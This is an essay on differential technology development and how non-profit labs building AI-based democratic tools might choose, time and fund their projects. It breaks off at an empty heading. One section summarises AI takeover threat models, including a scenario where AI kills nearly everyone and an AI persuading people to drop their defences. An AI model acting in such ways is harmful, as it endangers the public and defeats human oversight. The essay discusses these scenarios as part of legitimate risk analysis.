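# Differential technology development by non-profit labs that build AI tools for democracy

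## What differential technology development is

Differential technology development (DTD) is a strategy for lowering the risks of new technology by speeding up technologies that reduce a risk and delaying those that raise it, so that the protection is already in use when the danger comes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it in *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper about how humanity might destroy itself. Others have since applied it to biotechnology, encryption and artificial intelligence (AI).

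A few non-profit labs now apply differential technology development to democracy. A non-profit lab is an organisation that builds and studies technology. It can charge for its work, but it must keep any surplus in the organisation rather than distribute it to owners. These labs make democratic tools, meaning software that helps people form, express or combine their views for a public decision. A city might use one to collect several thousand residents' views on a housing plan and find out where they agree. Bostrom was thinking of engineered viruses and self-copying machines, so extending his idea to public consultations requires further argument.

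### Why bans are not enough

Bostrom doubted that banning a dangerous technology could work indefinitely, and he later generalized this doubt as the technology completion conjecture, which Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, quotes in *Differential Technology Development*. The conjecture is that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will sooner or later obtain "all important basic capabilities" that some possible technology could give them. For example, Charles Babbage imagined a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and by 1991 engineers had built most of it.

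Sandberg concedes that the conjecture is false if taken literally, because the number of possible machines grows so fast with the number of parts that there must be fairly simple ones nobody will ever make. He thinks this objection is irrelevant because the important question is whether someone who badly wants a significant capability can get it, and that has generally become easier over time. The conjecture also gives no dates. A technology that will certainly exist one day may still arrive ten years earlier or later, and DTD is an attempt to influence that timing.

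Bans have a mixed record. In the 1990s the US government used export controls to slow the spread of strong encryption, and largely failed, because anyone could copy the code and carry it across a border. A 1995 United Nations protocol prohibited laser weapons designed to blind people before any army had used one in battle, and states have mostly respected it, although some have developed lasers that dazzle. Most countries banned human reproductive cloning after the birth of Dolly the sheep. Sandberg thinks that ban has held simply because hardly anyone wants the technology.

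From these and many other cases, Sandberg concludes that bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, when few people want it, or when a single body decides on the ban and enforces it. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when the incentives are strong, or when many parties share the decision. None of the bans he reviews was completely effective. By these criteria, software seems hard to ban, and AI software seems harder still because so many people want it.

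The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks this line of reasoning gives up on bans too quickly. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), he compares them to the locks on a house, which are worth having even though they will not stop a determined burglar. He suggests that public opposition to nuclear power plausibly stopped or delayed some kinds of reactor by making them expensive to develop, without any direct prohibition. His earlier *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) points out that societies also decided to give up or restrict asbestos and the gases that damage the ozone layer, although these were profitable. These are good examples, but Bostrom did not quite hold the position they count against. He accepted that leaky regulation might be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals. He was concerned with technologies for which a single breach could be fatal, where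 a ban that works nine times in ten would offer little protection.

### From Bostrom's proposal to advice for funders

People practiced differential technology development before it had a name. Sandberg traces it to the followers of the Chinese philosopher Mo Zi, who in the Warring States era tried to make aggressive war impractical by spreading knowledge of how to defend a besieged city.

Bostrom started from the idea that people have some power over how fast technologies develop, and possibly over their order, even where they have none over whether a technology ever appears. He defined differential technological development as trying to slow the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". In biology that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological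 weapons for as long as possible. The order matters because the spread of a technology is so hard to reverse. If many independent powers acquire a weapon before there is a defence against it, the world is exposed until that defence arrives.

Sandberg gives a historical example of how much the order in which technologies are developed can matter, even if the same ones are eventually developed. He sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long-range sea voyages. If vaccines had come first, he argues, the peoples of the Americas would have escaped the massive epidemics that followed contact with Europe.

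A DTD project should therefore be judged by how much earlier a tool comes into use because of it. A lab gains no time by building an excellent tool that a company would have released the same month.

Bostrom returned to the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he asked how the timing of advanced AI relative to other technologies would change the dangers. For some years, only a small circle of people concerned with catastrophic risk discussed the idea. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) tried to bring it to research funders and regulators. Sandberg, a co-author, gives their definition in his chapter of the same name: "Leverage risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing."

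*Differential technology development* (2022) argued that work on responsible innovation had mostly tried to shape one technology at a time. A funder who looks across a portfolio can see that some technologies make others safer or unnecessary, and can spend accordingly. The paper's original abstract presented this approach as a "responsible innovation principle" for government research funders, regulators, philanthropists and companies.

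The claim has since become more modest. By the December 2023 revision, Sandbrink and colleagues were calling DTD a "consideration" rather than a "principle", and they described it as one lens for generating options, which then need a more rounded assessment. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), dropped the old name. A grantmaker can therefore use DTD to shortlist projects, but a good fit with DTD is not by itself a reason to fund one. In all versions, the approach also depends on being able to foresee what a technology will do and to shift when it arrives. In the abstracts, Sandbrink and colleagues claim at most that each of these is "sometimes viable".

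Foresight may be the harder of the two. Many analysts of Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" missile shield argued that it would make an American first strike more likely, since the United States would have less to fear from retaliation, even though a shield looks purely defensive. Nielsen uses the case to show how often well-informed people disagree about what counts as protective. Parts of Bostrom's own 2002 list have aged badly, including surveillance, which Nielsen expects to increase risk by default, and superintelligence, which few people would now want to speed up for the sake of safety. Part of the difficulty is dual use, meaning that the same features of a technology serve both helpful and harmful ends. Nielsen keeps the category but asks that independent people with different backgrounds regularly re-evaluate whether a given line of work still belongs in it.

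### Three kinds of protective technology, and where democratic tools fit

Sandbrink and colleagues distinguish three ways in which one technology can reduce the risk from another, and Sandberg supplies examples of each.

A safety technology changes the risky technology itself. From the 1960s the United States fitted nuclear weapons with permissive action links, coded locks meant to prevent unauthorised use. But the military resented the locks, installed them slowly and may have set the codes to all zeros for years. Sandberg observes that protection often does little when engineers add it late.

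A defensive technology reduces the damage from a risky technology without changing the risky technology itself. Seat belts and airbags, for example, make crashes less deadly but leave the car's basic technology the same.

A substitute technology provides the same benefit as a riskier one. Solar power, which can replace coal, is probably the best evidence that deliberate acceleration is possible in peacetime. Governments and firms kept investing while solar electricity was still uncompetitive, and the price of a solar module fell by about 20% with every doubling of the total volume shipped.

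Most democratic tools are built around deliberation, a discussion in which people weigh reasons and may change their views before a decision. Deliberation works well among twenty people but badly among twenty thousand, because nobody can read or hear everything the others say. Polis, one of the best-known tools, deals with this by letting participants write short statements and vote on one another's. Software then groups people who vote alike and identifies statements that otherwise opposed groups agree on. The result is an opinion map, which displays many people's statements or votes grouped by similarity.

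Newer tools add a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and can read, summarise and write it. One example is Talk to the City, from the AI Objectives Institute, a non-profit lab. An LLM can work through comments written in people's own words, so participants don't have to vote, but this raises the question of how accurately the summary or map reflects what they said, including those in the minority.

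All of this is hard to place among the three kinds. An opinion map is not a safety technology like the coded locks, because it doesn't change any weapon, virus or AI model. It could be called a substitute only in a loose sense. A council that consults residents this way benefits because it no longer has to rely on the loudest voices at a public meeting or on social media, but DTD was invented for a different sort of hazard.

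In his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, classed tools that protect public discussion from deception as defensive technology. His main example was Community Notes, which attaches corrections to Twitter posts when users from across the political spectrum approve of them. He admitted that he could fairly be accused of "shoehorning" Polis into the same category, because defence protects well-meaning people from attackers, whereas Polis helps well-meaning people reach agreement with each other. He called this "democracy acceleration" and treated it as separate from defence.

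A seat belt directly reduces the harm from a crash, whereas a democratic tool influences a decision, which may or may not then reduce a risk. A lab building such a tool therefore has to show both that the tool improves decisions and that those decisions reduce the risk. Evidence for the first, such as people understanding each other better or a council changing its plan, is not evidence for the second.

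AI tools for democracy can also be dual use, meaning that they can serve harmful purposes as well as good ones. Sandberg names LLMs as a case where misuse was easy to foresee, since a system that writes fluently will also write scams and disinformation. An opinion map that helps a city council find common ground could help a repressive government identify its critics. Many democratic tools are also open source, so anyone may use, change and share their code. This allows citizens to check how a tool treats their views, but it also means that nobody can recall the tool after its release, as was true of encryption software in the 1990s.

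### Two neighbouring ideas

Some of the awkwardness goes away if the goal is to accelerate wisdom. In 2012, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon proposed differential intellectual progress, in which society's wisdom, philosophical sophistication and understanding of risk would grow faster than its technological power. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* takes up their proposal and opens with Isaac Asimov's complaint that science gathers knowledge faster than society gathers wisdom.

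The Alignment Forum entry *Differential intellectual progress* explains why the balance matters for AI. Building a safe and very capable AI system requires both the capability and a theory of how to make it safe, while building an unsafe one requires only the capability. Progress on capability alone therefore brings unsafe AI closer, even though safe AI also depends on that progress.

DTD concerns which technologies are developed and when. Differential intellectual progress concerns what people understand, which a new argument or a better school curriculum could advance as much as a machine could. Democratic tools belong partly to both, because they are technologies meant to improve judgement. They fit more naturally under differential intellectual progress than under any of the three kinds of protective technology, but the goal is much vaguer. A funder can find out when a vaccine became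 available, whereas there is no agreed way to tell when a society became wiser.

Buterin's own programme, defensive acceleration or d/acc, stays closer to technology. He credits DTD as its root, and to readers who already know DTD he describes d/acc as a re-branding with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values. The "d" stands for defence, decentralisation, democracy and differential. He connects the first three by arguing that people can govern themselves without a powerful protector where defence is easy, as the Swiss have done in their mountains, but tend to end up under whoever is strongest where attack is easy. D/acc therefore rules out some measures that plain DTD would allow. Bostrom's list of risk-reducing technologies included surveillance, because it makes regulation easier to enforce, whereas Buterin distrusts any plan that gives a small group great and opaque power in the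 hope that they will use it well.

Buterin included Polis in his restatement, *d/acc* (2025). He added a second axis to his chart of technologies, running from "survive" to "thrive", and observed that the tools at the two ends have a lot in common. Community Notes, built for a hostile environment, and Polis, built for a reasonably cooperative one, are based on very similar ideas. This makes the case for Polis somewhat stronger than it was in 2023, but the similarity does not show that Polis makes anybody safer.

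He also replied to the criticism he found most compelling, from people who work on AI safety. They argued that if very powerful AI is only a few years away, there is no time to wait for good technologies to mature, and governments must slow the bad ones as well. Buterin had offered no specific plan for that in 2023, but he now supported legal liability for harm caused by AI. If stronger measures proved necessary, he favoured having the ability in place to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. These proposals restored the delaying half of Bostrom's original idea to d/acc. A small non-profit lab cannot impose such delays, but it can make a tool available earlier, and it needs to do so quickly if the critics are right about the timing.

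### Why some labs extend the strategy to democracy

The AI Objectives Institute adopted DTD by name in 2023. The argument for applying the strategy to democratic tools is that most protective measures require a public decision at some point. Someone has to vote to fund vaccines, set liability rules for AI, or agree to a treaty on lasers. A society that makes these decisions badly will use even good protective technology late or not at all. Improving them might therefore help it handle every other risk, including those nobody has foreseen.

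Bostrom's founding text supports this. He singled out technologies that reduce a broad range of threats, including those that make people smarter "individually and collectively", and counted traditions that help democracies prosper among the developments that are good in almost any scenario. Nielsen points out that voting, civil rights and the extension of the suffrage were some of the largest advances in the history of civilisation, and that technology sometimes helped such norms and sometimes hindered them. Better collective decisions could also strengthen the weaker half of DTD, which is restraining dangerous technologies. Bans often fail because any one of the many parties involved can go ahead alone, and Sandberg's remedy is better coordination and institutions.

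The pace of AI adds urgency. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* asks readers to imagine a century of discoveries like those of 1925 to 2025, which included penicillin and the atomic bomb, compressed into a decade. Parliaments and public inquiries spent years on each of those discoveries. At ten times the speed, they would face several at once, and a way to find out within a week what a population thinks, and why, would be much more useful than it is now.

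These arguments all rest on plausibility. A well-informed public can deliberate carefully and still vote for the dangerous option because it wants the jobs or fears a rival country. Democratic tools are attractive because they might help with every risk, but this also makes it hard to show that they have reduced any particular one.

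## Choosing which democratic tools to speed up

A lab that accepts the case for DTD still has to decide what to build. Opinion maps, fact-checkers, forecasting systems and negotiation assistants could all improve public decisions, and a small organisation can afford to work on only one or two of them. Four questions help to narrow the list:

- Does the tool reduce a risk that the lab can name?
- Would someone else release it soon anyway?
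- Can a small lab bring it forward?
- Who else gains from having it early?

Asking the questions in this order saves effort. A tool that reduces no particular risk may still be worth building, but not for the sake of differential technology development. A lab doesn't need to ask how fast it can work if a company is about to release the same tool.

### The AI Objectives Institute's answer

In 2023, the AI Objectives Institute explained how differential technology development (DTD) would guide its research and development. The strategy appealed to the institute partly because it can work without a perfect forecast of what a technology will do. A lab can also apply DTD at any stage of development and does not have to oppose existing commercial incentives directly. Even without an exact forecast, though, a lab must know whether a tool will raise or lower a risk.

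The institute sorted possible work into three categories. The first covers ways of building AI that people can govern more easily, such as the Open Agency Architecture. In this design, people and AI systems handle separate, verified parts of a problem, and humans oversee the points where the parts connect. The second covers technologies that help a population notice threats, defend itself and make informed decisions at critical moments. The institute's examples were software that identifies machine-generated content and software that helps people work out what they want. The third covers experiments with fitting new AI capabilities into society in ways that do good and that people can still correct.

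Talk to the City, the institute's opinion-mapping tool, fits best among the technologies for informed decisions, although the institute listed it under a separate heading, "scalable coordination". The institute had in mind uses ranging from decisions in trade unions to finding out what people in refugee camps need.

The AI Objectives Institute also said it planned to apply only existing models and do no research into scaling them up. This is a sensible rule for a DTD lab, because making models more powerful would bring forward the changes that its tools are supposed to prepare people for.

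To choose more rigorously, the institute also planned a paper that would model the choice as an iterated game, in which players decide repeatedly and each round changes the next. In each round, civilisation uses some of its capabilities, which either adds to or uses up its autonomy and so affects how responsibly it can use later capabilities. The institute hoped to find properties of the world that would keep things improving if people maintained them. One candidate was justified confidence that what AI systems say is usually true, because it would help people keep telling true information from false. The institute does not appear to have published the paper. Without it, the institute can use the three categories to decide what kind of work belongs in the portfolio, but not to rank the projects that qualify.

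The categories also leave out who else might build the same tool. The institute gives a brief argument about risk. It sees the failure to deal with threats to humanity's survival as a failure of social coordination, so it expects better public deliberation to reduce those threats. That may be right, but a funder could make the same argument for almost any tool that helps people talk to each other.

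### Naming the risk

In *Nature* in December 2008, Daniel Sarewitz of Arizona State University and Richard Nelson of Columbia University proposed an older, stricter test, consisting of three rules for recognising the social problems that technology can fix. Sandberg adopts these rules as conditions for DTD. Sarewitz and Nelson mainly compared vaccines with the teaching of reading, according to ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*. Society values both and researchers have studied both at length, but only disease prevention has made great progress.

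Under the first rule, the technology itself must provide most of the causal link between the problem and the solution. A vaccine does almost everything needed to prevent the disease, so it works reliably even in a badly run health system. For DTD, Sandberg takes this to mean that a protective technology should ideally act directly on the problem the risky technology causes. Democratic tools fail this rule because they can reduce a risk only by influencing decisions.

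The second rule requires a measure of success that hardly anyone disputes. People have objected to vaccines on moral and practical grounds since their earliest use, but the results were hard to dispute, which allowed doctors, parents, schools and insurers to work towards the same end. Democratic tools have such measures only for intermediate results. A lab can count participants, time the analysis, or check a summary against the original comments, but it has no comparable way to show that a council made a better decision. Residents who wanted a different decision will probably deny that it was better.

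The third rule is that research helps most when it improves a standardised technical core that already exists. The vaccine has been such a core for more than two centuries. Democratic tools meet this rule fairly well. Polis already has a working method for grouping people by their votes, and LLMs can summarise text, so a lab can improve both without inventing anything fundamental. But this core only collects and sorts opinions, and nobody has an equally standard method for getting an institution to act on them.

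The tools clearly fail the condition of direct effect, mostly fail that of an agreed measure, and partly meet that of a technical core. Sarewitz advises against expecting research that does not meet the rules to succeed in the short or medium term, or advertising it as likely to. He sees such programmes as exploring new approaches, with success possible only over the long term and a significant chance of failure. Many good research projects fit that description, but it is awkward for DTD because a protective technology has to arrive before a particular danger does.

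Sandberg reaches a similar view for different reasons. He thinks DTD has most support where people can judge a technology's effects correctly, which is easier when the effects are direct. It has less support where the effects work through several steps, or where the technology is general-purpose and its uses are hard to predict. A democratic tool built on an LLM has both problems. In its favour, he thinks extra effort speeds up a technology most when few people have studied it, or when it is simple or has an existing core. He also regards being unglamorous as a good sign, and a tool that sorts eleven thousand replies to a consultation on bus routes fits that description.

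A poor result on this test need not rule a project out. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz (2016) propose using the Sarewitz–Nelson rules as a screening procedure within a wider process of technology choice and policymaking. A lab can also use the rules to narrow its aim. "Strengthening democracy" fails all of them, but a lab could instead aim to help a health ministry find out within a week, rather than three months, why people are refusing a new vaccine. The risk is then specific, the ministry can time the result, and there are fewer steps between the tool and the harm it is meant to prevent. The ministry could still ignore what it learns, but the lab would know what to look for.

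### Whether protective technology can be enough

Some researchers doubt that even well-chosen protective technologies can keep up with advanced AI. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) consider a world where governments regulate AI lightly, powerful models spread to almost everyone, and society relies on defensive acceleration for protection. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI development. They argue that defence would have to succeed in every important domain at once, while some technologies, such as biological weapons, appear much easier to use for attack than to defend against. They add that threats of retaliation cannot make up for weak defences, because they do not deter suicide terrorists. Barnett and Scher accept that defensive acceleration might avoid some risks, but they want governments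 to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development everywhere.

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) shares part of this worry. He agrees that the order in which inventions arrive often matters, but thinks some could be extremely hard to defend against no matter what people develop first. DTD can help with such an invention only by delaying the research that leads to it.

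Vitalik Buterin gave the fullest defence of the protective approach in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, describes how superhuman AI might arrive by 2027 and, in one ending, kill nearly everyone by 2030 with biological weapons. Buterin objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers in the scenario while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. He argues that if AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-best AI can install air filters and sensors in buildings.

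He roughly estimates that better air might cut the transmission of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warning of infection by 3, and a stronger immune response by 1.5. Together these would cut transmission by a factor of 18, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so even an incomplete defence could deter it if its attack were very likely to fail in part. This is a fair answer for that kind of attacker, but it does not help with Barnett and Scher's terrorist.

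In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025), who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, agreed that preparation could defeat any particular method of attack, but expected power to be too concentrated by then for anyone to prepare. He feared that the defenders would lose if their AI systems were six months behind. In the same discussion, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that people build defences in advance at all, and asked why nobody had already made an AI that could talk people out of psychosis brought on by AI. Tom Davidson, who studies AI progress, was more hopeful because installing physical infrastructure takes years, so a six-month lag in AI might not decide the outcome.

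Buterin calls his own arguments speculative, and most of the dispute concerns viruses and hacking. Democratic tools are relevant partly because an AI might persuade people that they do not need to defend themselves. Buterin would like everyone to have a personal AI that warns them of manipulation, but admits that this would be very difficult to achieve on a short timeline. It would be easier to equip the people who directly make the decisions, such as politicians, civil servants and some company staff, many of whom already consult several AIs. A lab in a hurry might reasonably start with those users, but a tool used only by officials does little to bring the public into decisions, which is usually the lab's purpose.

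Better ways of finding agreement might also help with the critics' own remedy, an international halt, which needs political agreement. Barnett and Scher list among their open questions how to build a common understanding of AI risks and get different parties to support an Off Switch. The Course Correct's *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* makes a related argument, that people who work on catastrophic risk invest too much in defensive technology and too little in political institutions.

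In one hypothetical example, a country builds impenetrable walls to keep out a neighbour. A second neighbour has biological weapons but has never used them, for fear that the disease would spread back across the border. The walls remove that fear, so a defence against one enemy makes an attack by another more likely. An alliance with the second neighbour might have been a better investment.

The argument that defence is too weak is therefore a weaker objection to democratic tools than to air filters or vaccines. But that doesn't show that the tools work. The institutions the essay refers to build alliances, investigate risks and neutralise threats, which is very different work from running a consultation on a housing plan.

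### Whether the tool would arrive anyway

Nielsen gives the best general guide to what markets will supply without help. Markets provide safety well when the customer bears the risk and can see it. The first commercial jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, never really recovered after three crashed within a year, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. Markets do much worse when harm falls on third parties, takes decades to appear, is spread thinly over many people, or is hard to measure. In such cases, he argues, they may even promote technologies whose risks exceed their benefits.

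He is unsure that other institutions will make up for this. Societies have dealt with acid rain and the ozone hole mostly through arrangements built for each problem, often mixing government action and open collaboration. He suggests that the slowdown in economic growth since about 1970 may partly reflect a gradual shift towards managing risk this way. He makes clear that this is speculation, and economists have other explanations. He concludes more broadly that liberal societies do not yet give DTD enough priority, and that nobody knows how to change this while keeping them liberal.

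A badly informed public decision harms many people slightly, and hardly anyone can trace the harm to its cause. Companies therefore have little reason to build tools that prevent it, so a non-profit lab may be able to bring these tools forward by more than it could in a profitable field. But many businesses will pay for software that summarises meetings or analyses customer surveys, so a lab that builds a general summariser is probably competing with companies that will build one first.

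*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, gives rough estimates, based on judgement, of how far an AI application could be brought forward. Forethought finds it hard to imagine speeding up an important application by decades, because companies will build most valuable applications soon after they become possible. The gain might be only a few weeks or months for the most obviously profitable or fashionable applications, but it could be many months or even years where the incentives are weak or the application is hard to envisage.

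Forethought thinks that people worried about existential risk should put far more effort into speeding up beneficial AI applications, with around 30% of them making it a focus now. It recommends speeding up three groups of applications. Epistemic tools help people understand their situation, for example by forecasting or checking facts. Coordination tools help groups reach and keep agreements, and include automated negotiation and ways of verifying a treaty without exposing secrets. Tools in the third group address specific dangers, for example by screening for pandemic viruses. Opinion maps are not on the list. They are closest to the coordination tools, but Forethought's main examples of those involve labs and nations trying to avoid a race rather than residents and councils.

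The case depends on how fast AI is changing. When capabilities improve every month, a lead of a few months can mean a much better tool. It can also change whether a danger or the protection against it arrives first. Lizka Vaintrob, who co-wrote the piece, gives the example of software for negotiating treaties. If the next large improvement would normally come in a month, getting it a month early could matter a great deal during a crisis. This reasoning is less convincing for a city plan that takes three years to prepare.

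Vaintrob also says that neglected applications tend to provide public goods or serve people who don't spend much on technology, such as government officials and policymakers. That is encouraging for labs that make democratic tools, since those are their customers. But these customers may not pay, in which case the labs need other funding.

### What a small lab can bring forward

A gap in the market is only useful if the lab can fill it. Sandberg points out that the freedom to go ahead alone undermines bans but helps protective projects. A protective technology needs only one willing funder, even if all the others wrongly turn it down. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, prefer speeding technologies up to slowing them down for the same reason, and add that speeding them up creates fewer enemies.

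Sandberg warns that differential technology development fails when people see the situation as zero-sum, as they may in politics. For example, a lobby group that benefits from poorly attended public meetings has a strong reason to oppose a tool that brings in ten thousand more residents.

Forethought lists several ways to speed up the development of an application, but not all of them suit a small lab. Such a lab mostly can't influence how AI companies allocate their computing power. It can more realistically collect specialised data, or write tests that measure how well a system does a task, which give developers a target to aim for. For a democratic tool, the lab could publish real consultation responses, with the participants' consent, alongside summaries that the participants had checked.

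A lab can also improve the software around an existing model. Vaintrob recalls Epoch AI research from about 2023 finding that better prompting, fine-tuning and supporting software could improve a model as much as using 5 to 30 times more computing power in training. The next model may make such improvements unnecessary, but she thinks the temporary lead can still be worth having.

Some barriers to adoption have little to do with AI. Officials may need a clearer interface, stronger privacy protection, or a supplier they trust. Vaintrob repeatedly raises the worry that nobody will use these tools, and suggests designing for particular users or improving platforms that people already use. Funders can help without building anything, for example by promising to pay once a fact-checking tool reaches a certain number of users.

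AI agents now write most of the code at the leading AI companies, which changes how much a non-profit lab can gain by speeding up a tool. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt anticipated this problem in March 2025. They warned that companies may already have taken the best opportunities, and that automation may later make a charity's work trivially easy to repeat. Companies may also respond to a charity's investment by putting their own money elsewhere, so that progress returns to its former path. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt did not think this ruled out the strategy, because the effects might take a year or two to appear and would be weaker in some fields than in others.

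Coding agents can shrink a lab's lead over a company if the company builds more slowly, but not if it only starts later. Suppose a lab could finish a tool in 6 months and a company in 18, both starting today, so the lab delivers it 12 months sooner. If agents make both three times as fast, the lab finishes in month 2 and the company in month 6, and the lead falls to 4 months. Suppose instead that the company also needs only 6 months but will not start for a year because it sees no customers. With agents, the lab finishes in month 2 and the company in month 14, so the lead is still 12 months.

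Coding agents therefore reduce the gain from a lab's work where slow programming caused the delay, and much less where lack of interest did. But they also let more people compete with the lab. A council employee or a volunteer may now be able to build in a weekend what once needed a funded team, and could do so while no company is interested. A lab that contributes only a working prototype has probably lost much of its advantage.

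Other parts of the work depend less on code. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommend areas that are slow to automate, such as work that needs human input, and prefer good datasets to software written for one model. For a lab that makes democratic tools, this slower work includes recruiting residents who rarely take part, finding out whether they recognise themselves in the results, and persuading a cautious public body to try something new. Agents can draft emails to a town clerk, but a working relationship with that clerk takes years to build. If the gain from writing software early is now small, these slower tasks should take up more of the budget.

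### Who else gains

Releasing a tool early also gives AI developers early access to it. Some people worry that any useful application will hasten very powerful AI by attracting money and attention. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that this depends on the application. Automated negotiation is peripheral to core AI research. It might speed AI up by adding to the excitement and slow it down by drawing talented people away from other AI work, and they expect the net effect to be very small. Tools that automate research could have a larger effect, because methods that work in one field may spread to others. A funder considering such a tool has to weigh the benefit of having it early against what society could have done with the extra time before powerful AI arrived.

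Democratic tools are more like the negotiation software. An opinion map does not help anyone train a better model, and a few consultations add almost nothing to the income of the company whose model summarises the responses. A lab can avoid contributing to more capable models by deciding not to work on scaling, as the AI Objectives Institute has.

The distribution of power is a more serious concern. Forethought warns that some coordination tools could help small cliques gain and keep power at everyone else's expense. Nielsen argues more broadly that differential technology development shifts power towards people who understand technology, because it assumes that the cure for technology is more technology. This should especially worry a lab that works on democracy. If only its own engineers can explain how ten thousand comments became five themes, they have gained influence over the decision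 without a democratic mandate.

Who has access to a tool also matters. Nielsen observes that even a vaccine can serve an attacker if one group can deny it to another. Similarly, an opinion map can give the mayor's office an advantage over the opposition if the opposition cannot search it.

A lab can combine these considerations in a rough calculation of the time gained on each side. The following example is invented. Without the lab, a tool would come into use in month 18. The lab brings this forward to month 6. If every suitable public body used the tool, it would produce 10 units of benefit a month. Only 20% do, so the benefit is 2 units a month. If everyone who might misuse it did so, the harm would be 40 units a month. Only 3% do, so the harm is 1.2 units a month. The net value of the lab's work is then

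(monthly benefit × months gained by good users) − (monthly harm × months gained by misusers).

If both groups gain 12 months, the benefit is 24 units and the harm is 14.4, so the net benefit is 9.6. The project is worthwhile, but not by a wide margin, since raising misuse from 3% to 5% would reduce that to zero. Changing the dates has a larger effect.

| What happens | Months gained by good users | Months gained by misusers | Benefit | Harm | Net |
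|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups would have waited until month 18 | 12 | 12 | 24 | 14.4 | 9.6 |
| The same, with misuse at 5% | 12 | 12 | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| Misusers would have had the tool by month 9 | 12 | 3 | 24 | 3.6 | 20.4 |
| A company would have released it to everyone in month 9 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Public bodies do not start using it until month 15 | 3 | 12 | 6 | 14.4 | −8.4 |

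If misusers would have had the tool by month 9 anyway, the lab gives them only three extra months, and the net value more than doubles to 20.4. Misuse would then have to reach 20% before it cancelled the benefit. Misusers could have the tool that early if they are likely to be rich. A free opinion map adds little for a government that already pays contractors to analyse public opinion, but it helps a small town that could never afford them a lot. A lab should therefore prefer tools that give ordinary public bodies something that powerful organisations already have.

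The bottom row shows the opposite case. The tool is ready in month 6, but public bodies spend nine months on approvals and training while misusers start at once. The monthly benefit and harm are the same as in the top row, but the project now does more harm than good. The delay affects the result because it occurs only with the lab's earlier release. Without the lab, the tool would have come in month 18 and gone straight into use. If the delay were the same with or without the lab, it would cancel out, because good users would still start 12 months earlier.

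The calculation assumes that benefit and harm are constant from month to month and that the lab makes no difference after month 18. Neither assumption is likely to hold if an early consultation builds lasting trust or early misuse puts a critic in prison. The percentages are also guesses, and a lab that wants its project to go ahead will tend to guess favourably. The lab should ask outsiders for their own estimates, and should focus most on the dates.

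Once a lab has the dates, it may find that an earlier release is worse. Suppose the lab in the bottom row delays release until month 12 and spends the extra six months helping public bodies with approvals and training, so that they can start using the tool on the day of release. Both groups then gain six months. The benefit is 12 units and the harm is 7.2, so a net loss of 8.4 units becomes a net gain of 4.8.

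## Choosing a legal form and paying for the work

A lab that delays a release for six months to prepare public bodies must keep paying its staff, and someone must have the authority to approve the delay. In a company, the owners ultimately decide, while in a non-profit the decision belongs to a board whose members own no shares in it. A lab's legal form and the length of its grants therefore both affect how well it can follow differential technology development.

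### Why a builder might choose a non-profit

A good consultation benefits many people a little, so no single customer will pay what it is worth, and the most likely customers have little money or move slowly. In late 2025 the city of Oakland, California, invited AI suppliers to test their products with its staff for 16 weeks. City of Oakland's *Request for Information (RFI)* (2025) listed 30 possible uses. The city offered suppliers feedback but no fee, and said that successful pilots "could open doors to long-term agreements". A large company can treat four months of unpaid work as marketing, but a small start-up would need investors to fund it and might still end up without a contract.

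Tax filings show that the existing labs earn little from customers. The AI Objectives Institute earned $4,179 from services in 2024, about 0.2% of its $1.83 million income, according to its filing on the data site Siviq. The Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, earned nothing from services that year. Its filing, also on Siviq, shows at most $244,450 in such earnings over five years, about 7% of its income. This is partly deliberate, since the project lets anyone use its hosted version of Polis for free.

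An investor would reasonably ask such a lab to find richer customers, such as market researchers or campaign strategists. The AI Objectives Institute instead emphasises uses of AI "not on the default path of for-profit ventures" in its self-description on P2P Foundation's *AI Objectives Institute* page. In its 2023 account of differential technology development, the institute added that an organisation that isn't trying to scale up models can explore designs that competition discourages companies from trying.

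Investors' offers can tempt a non-profit lab to change its legal form. Herschander, in *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race*, reports that a prominent venture capitalist promised to raise $100 million for EleutherAI, a non-profit lab that develops open-source AI models, if it gave up its non-profit status. The sum was more than 30 times the lab's annual budget, but its leader, Stella Biderman, declined. One of Herschander's interviewees in the Chronicle of Philanthropy describes a recurring pattern in which a technical advance attracts investors and "distorts the field, usually for a few years".

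Foundations still ask Biderman, "How do we know you won't pull an OpenAI?" OpenAI began as a non-profit and later created a company to raise money from investors. A funder who wants a tool to stay in public hands should therefore check both the lab's current status and what its founding documents allow.

A lab that gives its tool away also learns less from its users. A council that pays even a small sum probably intends to use the tool and will complain if it doesn't work, whereas one that accepts a free trial may only be curious. Charging for training or support would give a lab some of this information while keeping the software free. Fees can also bring in useful income. The Computational Democracy Project reported $180,452 of earned income for 2021, over a fifth of its total that year.

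### Comparing the legal forms

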